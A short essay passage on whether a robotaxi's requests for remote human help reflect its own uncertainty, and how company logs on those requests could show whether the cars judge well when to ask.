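A robotaxi has some doubt of its own, in this sense, if its requests for help cluster at the junctions where it would otherwise have gone wrong, even if people still supply the answers. If it requests help at a dark traffic light because its engineers programmed it to, the doubt is the engineers' rather than the car's.

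Company logs could distinguish the two. If assistants nearly always confirm what the car was about to do, most of its requests are unnecessary and it is poor at identifying when it needs help. If their answers often change its plan, it asks when it needs help but relies on people to interpret the signal. If those changes become rarer each year, and errors don't rise among cars that proceed without asking, the cars have learned to make these judgements themselves.
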